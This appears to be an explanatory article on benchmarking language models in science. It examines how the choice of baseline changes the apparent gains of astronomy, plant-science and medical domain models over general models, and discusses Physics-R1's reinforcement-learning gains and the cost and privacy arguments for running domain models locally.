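The researchers also separated the 18 theory problems that require picturing positions and angles in space from the other 31.

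| Model | Geometric problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.2% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.4% | 70.3% |

All five models scored 13 to 25 points lower on geometry. The size of the gap is uncertain because a few long problems carry most of the marks. GPT-5 scored 59% on the 2024 geometry problems, two of which carried 150 of the 190 marks. It scored almost 100% on the 2022 geometry problems, better than on the rest of that year's paper. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have improved.

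One of the two long problems from 2024 asks where on Earth the centre of a solar eclipse falls. Let $\vec M$ be the position of the Moon measured from the Earth's centre, and $\hat u$ a vector of length 1 pointing from the Sun towards the Moon. The axis of the Moon's shadow runs through the points $\vec M + k\hat u$, where $k$ is the distance beyond the Moon. It meets the Earth's surface, at radius $R$, where

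$$|\vec M + k\hat u|^2 = R^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives a quadratic equation for $k$:

$$k^2 + 2k\,(\vec M\cdot\hat u) + |\vec M|^2 - R^2 = 0.$$

The smaller solution is the point where the shadow first reaches the ground. A solver then converts that point to latitude and longitude.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set this up correctly. The axis of the Moon's shadow usually misses the Earth's centre, but the other three models assumed that the centres of the Sun, Moon and Earth lie on one straight line. That would make the axis pass through the Earth's centre and centre the eclipse directly beneath the Moon. If the axis misses by 3,000 km, the assumption puts the eclipse about 3,100 km from where it should be, even if the remaining algebra is correct.

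GPT-5 made an error in a later part of the same problem, which requires an angle from a triangle drawn on a sphere. It used the wrong angle in its formula and treated two different angles as equal. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got that part right.

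## Comparing domain models with general models

The strongest general models now solve most well-defined physics problems, so a laboratory may wonder whether it still needs a model trained for its own field. The usual evidence is the specialization gain, which is the domain model's score minus a general model's score. In one recent astronomy study, changing the general model changes the sign of the gain.

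### What each baseline measures

Developers usually build a domain model from an existing general model, its *base*. They train the base on the field's texts, teach it to follow instructions, and often add general exercises in mathematics or reasoning. If the finished model beats the base, any of these could be the cause. A fair test of the effect of the field's texts therefore keeps everything else the same: the base and its size, the instruction training, the questions and prompt, the number of attempts and the grader.

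An astronomer choosing a model for daily work gains little from knowing that a domain model beats its own base model if a third model beats both.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same base with the same general fine-tuning, but without the field's material | Did the field's texts help? |
| The instruction-trained version that the base's developer released | Is the domain model better than the model that was already available? |
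| The best general model that runs on the same hardware | Which model should a laboratory run itself? |
| The best general model of any kind | Which model should someone use who has no such limits? |

The first baseline is the most expensive, because someone has to train a second model with the field's material left out.

A fair test also needs enough questions. Suppose a domain model is really 5 percentage points better than its baseline, and exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the paired difference, calculated as for translated questions, is about $0.44/\sqrt{n}$. A tester needs about 620 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 200 questions, the chance is about 36%.

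### AstroSage on olympiad questions

The AstroSage models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on astronomy. They have 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Lama and colleagues tested them and 12 other models on the 204 US astronomy olympiad questions that need no image, and GPT-5 graded the answers. These are some of the scores, as a share of the available marks.

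| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 43.1% |
| **AstroSage 70B** | Astronomy | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 12.0% |
| **AstroSage 8B** | Astronomy | 10.0% |
| **AstroLLaMA 3 8B** | Astronomy | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | General | 3.4% |
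| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 1.7% |

AstroSage 70B scores 7.4 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which suggests that AstroSage's training helped. But it scores 37.5 points lower than GPT-5.5, so an astronomer who is free to choose is better off using GPT-5.5 for problems like these.

For the smaller model, the choice of baseline decides whether there is a gain at all. AstroSage 8B scored 8.3 points more than Llama 3.1 8B, and this is the gain that Lama and colleagues report. But Llama 3.1 8B earned about half as many marks as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model an eighth of its size. It is apparently the raw version, which had learned to continue a text but not to answer questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct has had that training, and AstroSage 8B is 2.0 points behind it. The reported gain therefore splits into two parts:

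$$\underbrace{(10.0-12.0)}_{\text{AstroSage vs Instruct}}+\underbrace{(12.0-1.7)}_{\text{Instruct vs raw}}=-2.0+10.3=8.3.$$

On these figures, learning to answer questions improves scores by more than the whole gain. The right baseline would be Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the study did not include it, so Llama 3 8B Instruct, from the previous Llama generation, serves as a stand-in.

Lama and colleagues did use Llama 3 8B Instruct as the baseline for AstroLLaMA 3 8B, another astronomy model, and reported a loss of 3.7 points. Against the raw Llama 3.1 8B, AstroLLaMA would have gained 6.6 points. The two small astronomy models' scores differ by less than 2 points, but the choice of baseline makes one look like a success and the other a failure.

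Several of these gaps are also small for a test of 204 questions. The standard errors in the table below are cautious because they treat each pair of scores as independent.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | +7.4 | 4.5 |
| AstroSage 70B and GPT-5.5 | −37.5 | 4.6 |
| AstroSage 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | +8.3 | 2.3 |
| AstroSage 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct | −2.0 | 3.1 |

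The last difference, a gain of 7.4 points, is inconclusive because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 16. A paired analysis would probably narrow the interval, because both models answered the same questions. If their marks have a correlation of more than about 0.3, which is likely for two models with the same base, the gain would be significant. However, many of the 204 questions are subparts of a shared problem, so the true uncertainty is larger than a formula that treats them as independent suggests. AstroSage 70B is probably better than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at these problems, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

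Even a real gain may not come from training on astronomy. *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest part of the 70B model's fine-tuning data is a general collection from Nvidia, with worked reasoning in science, mathematics and code. Training on this data could raise olympiad scores without any astronomy papers. Nvidia trained its own Llama-Nemotron models on the same collection, so testing one of them on the 204 questions would be a quick, rough check.

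The prompt, however, may have put AstroSage 70B at a disadvantage. It asked every model for a concise answer with only the essential reasoning, while AstroSage 70B has an optional mode in which it reasons at length first. The comparison also relies on a single judge, because Lama and colleagues had Claude re-mark AstroSage 70B's answers but not those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

### Why the same models do well on recall

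AstroSage 70B looks far stronger on AstroMLab 1, a set of multiple-choice questions written from review articles. De Haan and colleagues removed the questions that depended on a particular paper, leaving 3,846 for a test of 119 models.

| Model | Recall questions | Olympiad questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Instruct version on the olympiad) | 82.5% | 26.0% |
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0% | 33.3% |
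| Best general model tested | 90.3% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | 70.8% (GPT-5.5) |

On the recall questions, AstroSage 70B matched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which all came out months later. Its gain over Llama is about eight standard errors, too large to be due to chance. The 8B model gained almost as much over Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 81.9% against 75.7%.

The 70B AstroSage model outscored Llama by similar margins on the recall questions (6.5 percentage points) and the olympiad (7.4). But Llama had lost only 17.5 points on the recall questions, compared with 74.0 on the olympiad, so AstroSage recovered 37% of the lost points on the recall questions and only 10% on the olympiad.

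AstroSage's tie with the leading models may be partly a ceiling effect. At least 11 models scored between 87% and 90.3%, and some of the questions are vague or have outdated answers, so the best possible score may not be much higher. A harder recall test could show that AstroSage is better or worse than the general models.

The training material helps to explain the pattern. de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *AstroMLab 3*, describe the recipe for the 8B model:

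1. *Reading.* They continued Llama's pretraining on about 250,000 astronomy and gravitation papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks. They left out the review articles behind the test questions.
2. *Question practice.* A language model wrote over 11 million questions and answers from the papers. Another check by a language model kept the 8.8 million that got perfect ratings for correctness, relevance, overall quality and making sense without the paper.
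3. *Merging.* They averaged the result with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, giving weights of 75% and 25%.

Leaving the reviews out of the training data prevents the model from memorizing the source of a test question. But the facts in a review come from earlier papers, and the training data included many of those. The model was then trained on millions of questions that a language model had written from papers. Ting and colleagues made the test the same way, so the model's training was close to ideal preparation for this kind of question.

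An olympiad problem usually supplies the constants and relies on a few principles that appear many times in any large general model's training data. The gravitational atom, for example, needs only Newton's law of gravity and the definition of angular momentum. A model that fails it has probably gone wrong in the derivation, and training on more papers about galaxies won't help much with that. Research papers also often skip routine steps, so they are poor training data for learning to carry them out.

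The recall results fit this account in one more way. Most models with a reasoning mode did no better when de Haan and colleagues switched it on. Reasoning at length helps when an answer has to be worked out, but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

A model may also fail to recall facts it was trained on. The fine-tuning data for the 8B model included questions about the papers' titles, dates and first authors, but the model still couldn't reliably name a paper's first author from its identifier. de Haan and colleagues suggest that more passes through the data might help. A fact repeated in many papers is presumably much easier to learn than one that appears in a single record.

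Merging with Meta's model raised the 8B model's multiple-choice score, possibly because Meta's model contributed some astronomy knowledge. As a control, the team trained an unmerged copy on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same answer format. It scored almost the same as the merged model, so merging had mostly improved the way the model answered. Earlier AstroLLaMA models had often scored below their own base models, and inadequate instruction training was one of the likely causes.

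Claims that a domain model matches a general model quickly become outdated. In 2024 the 8B model scored 80.9% on AstroMLab 1, about the same as GPT-4o. On the cleaned set of 3,846 questions, GPT-4o scores 85.1% and the 8B model scores 81.9%.

### Comparisons that domain models lost

*SeedBench* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 2,264 questions about plant breeding, from the functions of genes to the best region for growing a variety. The three domain models did poorly.

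| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | General | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 54.2 |
| Aksara-v1-7B | Agriculture | 35.0 |
| QwQ-32B | General, reasoning | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | General | 31.4 |
| PLLaMa-13B | Plant science | 17.6 |
| PLLaMa-7B | Plant science | 16.5 |

PLLaMa-13B scored just over half as much as Qwen2-0.5B, a general model about 1/26 its size. Ying and colleagues suggest that training on narrow data weakened the domain models' ability to follow instructions. When the prompt included a worked example, the PLLaMa models often treated the example as the question. A lack of plant science knowledge is unlikely to explain the low score.

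The scoring may have made the problem worse. About three fifths of the questions are scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, so a correct answer can lose marks for being long or unusually worded. That would also explain the low score of QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning. QwQ-32B is unlikely to have less knowledge of plant breeding than a 7-billion-parameter model such as Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 48.5.

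SeedBench can help a breeder choose between these models, but its main results don't compare any domain model with its own base model, so they can't show whether the extra training did harm. Seven general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 26.6 and 53.5. Aksara's score is within that range, and its base model may have scored no better.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and harder test, with 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science based on experimental evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. Four science models averaged 25.0% on it, and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best science model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, while the best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

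All four science models belong to the Intern-S family, so their lower average may reflect one developer's choices. The general group includes several of the strongest commercial models of 2026. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialization from the effects of size, training and settings. As with SeedBench, the result can help someone choose among the tested models, but it doesn't show whether scientific training helped or hurt.

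The errors suggest why training on scientific papers might not be enough. The most common type, with a median share of a third across the 28 models, was reading an image too imprecisely, for instance when taking a value from a curve. The next most common, at 21.5%, was giving a familiar explanation instead of looking at the evidence. Training on more papers would do little to fix the first problem and might make the second worse.

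A domain model has also done well in chemistry, though the result is older. ChemDFM-13B scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o on SciKnowEval's reaction-prediction questions, which give the starting substances and require the model to name the product. ChemDFM's training on chemistry could help directly with this task. GPT-4o has many stronger successors, so a current comparison might turn out differently.

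In *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the general models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B mostly beat models specialized in biology, medicine, finance or law, and the gap grew with the amount of reasoning required. The study tested models on ontologies, which are formal catalogues of a field's concepts and their relations. Some questions asked for facts that an ontology states directly, such as whether a basenji is a kind of dog. Others required an inference, such as that a basenji is also a canid.

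Ollm-arxiv, a model fine-tuned to build such catalogues, scored 84.4% on direct relations and 64.2% on inferred ones. Qwen2.5-7B dropped only from 90.6% to 87.6%. The two models were built on different base models, so Ollm-arxiv's larger drop could predate its fine-tuning.

### A medical model and its own baseline

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), a study of medical jargon, comes much closer to a fair comparison. It tests Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical material. The two models have the same size and design, and they answered the same questions in the same format.

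| Task | Questions | Guessing | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right definition of a medical term | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Decide whether a word in a patient's record is jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The 2-point difference on definitions could be due to chance. On the second task, the general model was right and the medical one wrong 368 times, and the reverse happened 197 times. A split that uneven would be extremely unlikely if the models were equally good.

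In 367 of those 368 cases, the medical model labelled an ordinary word, such as "addiction" or "tablet", as jargon. It was also more confident than its accuracy justified, which is a serious fault in a clinic, where a doctor or patient may rely on answers that sound certain.

Keng and Sun then measured how accurate each internal component of the two models was by itself. They could do this because each answer is the sum of contributions from many components. The most important components were largely the same in both models, but the medical model relied too heavily on a few that favoured the answer "jargon". When Keng and Sun adjusted the components' weights, the medical model's score on the second task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The fine-tuning seems to have shifted the model's threshold for answering yes without removing much knowledge.

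This is good evidence that medical fine-tuning can fail to help, at least in one model and on two narrow tasks. The second task is a strange test of a medical model, since it asks what a person without medical training would find difficult. Keng and Sun note that UltraMedical's training procedure, rather than its medical content, could be responsible. They tried to train a controlled version to check this, but the results weren't good enough to use.

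### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Physics-R1 succeeded in a different way, by training on problems instead of text about physics. Yang started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small general model that can read images, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,268 physics problems.

For each problem, the model makes 16 attempts. An attempt $k$ earns a reward $r_k$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each reward with the average for that problem, $\bar r$, and divides by the spread of the rewards, $\sigma$:

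$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, $\bar r$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the wrong ones. If only one attempt is right, its value rises to +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. Problems that the model always or never solves give no training signal, and Yang removed these, which were about 22% of the total.

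Yang repeated the training three times with different random settings. These are the average scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the open-ended tests.

| Test | Base model | Physics-R1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysOlym-A (olympiad) | 8.0% | 26.3% | +18.3 |
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 39.6% | +15.7 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 39.3% | 46.2% | +6.9 |
| PhyX (multiple choice) | 73.7% | 77.8% | +4.1 |
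| PhysUniBench (undergraduate) | 35.3% | 34.5% | −0.8 |

The base model, size, questions and grader are the same in both columns, so the training changed the scores. The three runs scored 25.6%, 25.0% and 28.2% on PhysOlym-A, so the gain there is unlikely to be luck in training. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the first run's gain on that test was still large, at 13.2 points instead of 17.6.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better physics. Yang read 30 of the answers that had changed from wrong to right and found three common faults in the base model's answers. It often failed to commit to a final answer, took shortcuts that gave the right units but the wrong result, or didn't combine the information from several images. The first fault has little to do with physics. Gaps in knowledge remained, and both models still failed graduate-level problems in perturbation theory, a method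 for finding approximate solutions.

The training and test problems also have similar origins. PhysOlym-A and the larger collection from which Yang selected the training set both include Estonian olympiad problems and one teacher's olympiad handouts. Yang removed near-duplicates, but the model may still have learned the style of these sources. That could partly explain why the gain was largest on PhysOlym-A and why the undergraduate score didn't improve. The PhyX gain may be slightly inflated because Yang used that test to decide when to stop training.

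A control like the one for AstroSage 8B could separate these effects. The control would be the same base model, trained by the same method on mathematics problems and tested on PhysOlym-A. Any improvement over the base would come from finishing answers and reasoning more carefully in general, so Physics-R1's lead over the control would be a better estimate of the value of physics practice.

The result is less useful for choosing a model. Physics-R1 beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on PhysOlym-A but scored 7.1 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Yang's comparison includes no general model from 2026. Still, the whole experiment took about 360 processor-hours on modern chips, compared with about 28,600 on older chips for AstroSage 8B.

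### When a domain model is worth running

Accuracy on hard problems is only one reason to choose a model, and many of the arguments for domain models are practical.

- *Local use.* A laboratory can run an AstroSage model on its own computers, with no internet connection or account with an outside company.
- *Data control.* Patient records, unpublished measurements and commercial secrets can stay inside the building. For some institutions this is a legal requirement, and it rules out every model that runs only on its developer's servers.
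- *Cost.* A research agent may send a model millions of requests. de Haan and colleagues give the expense of commercial models as a main constraint on such agents in astronomy, and a small model that knows the field would make more experiments affordable.
- *Reproducibility.* A company can change or withdraw its model at any time, while a downloaded file stays the same. The surrounding software matters too. Yang found that a minor update to one program library moved scores by about 1.5 points, so a laboratory should keep the exact software versions with the model.

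But downloadable general models, such as GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, have the same advantages. On the astronomy olympiad questions, GPT-OSS 120B earned nearly twice as many marks as AstroSage 70B, and Gemma 4 31B did better with less than half the parameters. A laboratory that needs privacy and solves similar problems should therefore run one of these general models.

AstroSage 70B's advantage is in recall. It scored 89.0% on the review-article questions, compared with 85.7% for GPT-OSS 120B and 88.2% for DeepSeek-R1, which is almost ten times as large and needs much more expensive hardware. For an astronomer who wants a local model to answer questions about the literature, AstroSage 70B was the best choice for its size among the models compared. But the smaller version, AstroSage 8B, scored 2 points below GPT-OSS 20B.

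To combine accuracy and price, de Haan and colleagues calculate a value score relative to GPT-4:

$$\text{Value}=\frac{\text{Score}-\text{Score}_{\text{GPT-4}}}{3.5}+\log_{10}\frac{\text{Cost}_{\text{GPT-4}}}{\text{Cost}}.$$

The 3.5 comes from an earlier finding that models costing ten times as much typically scored 3.5 points higher. AstroSage 70B has a value of 5.55, the highest of the models mentioned here, compared with 4.98 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 4.83 for GPT-OSS 120B. These figures imply that AstroSage costs about a ninth as much to run as Gemini 3.0 Flash, but about 1.7 times as much as GPT-OSS 120B. Its lead over GPT-OSS 120B comes entirely from its accuracy on recall. If the formula used olympiad scores, GPT-OSS 120B would be far ahead.

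The formula leaves out the cost of training. AstroSage 70B took about 211,000 hours of processor time to train. Suppose training a similar model costs $200,000, and the model saves a tenth of a cent per question compared with an equally good general model. It would have to answer 200 million questions to recover the training cost. This calculation matters mainly to groups considering training their own model, because an astronomer who downloads a finished one doesn't pay for its training.

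A group considering a domain model should first see how well a general model does with access to the field's literature. Han and colleagues gave 11 models web search, and ten of them could also run code. All 11 scored higher than they had without tools. Qwen3.8 Flash improved most, from 36.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Nearly half of the corrections that the team traced to tools came from looking up facts, which training on a field's texts can also help with. Tools also made about one answer wrong for every three they corrected. If data controls rule out web search, a laboratory could give the model a local collection of papers, though the study didn't test this.

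A domain model's score also depends on how recent its base model is. On the recall questions, Llama 2 70B scored 72.6% and Llama 3.1 70B, released a year later, scored 82.5%. This 9.9-point gain from general progress was larger than the 6.5 points that astronomy training later added to Llama 3.1. A group that spends a year on a domain model may find that the next general model has caught up.

Astronomy models might do better if they were built on stronger general models. Lama and colleagues point out that the astronomy models they tested are not versions of the strongest general models, and they plan to study astronomy training on newer open ones. A clean test would give two copies of one such model the same general fine-tuning and train only one of them on astronomy texts. Comparing the two copies on the recall questions and the olympiad problems could show whether those texts help with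 derivation as well as with facts.
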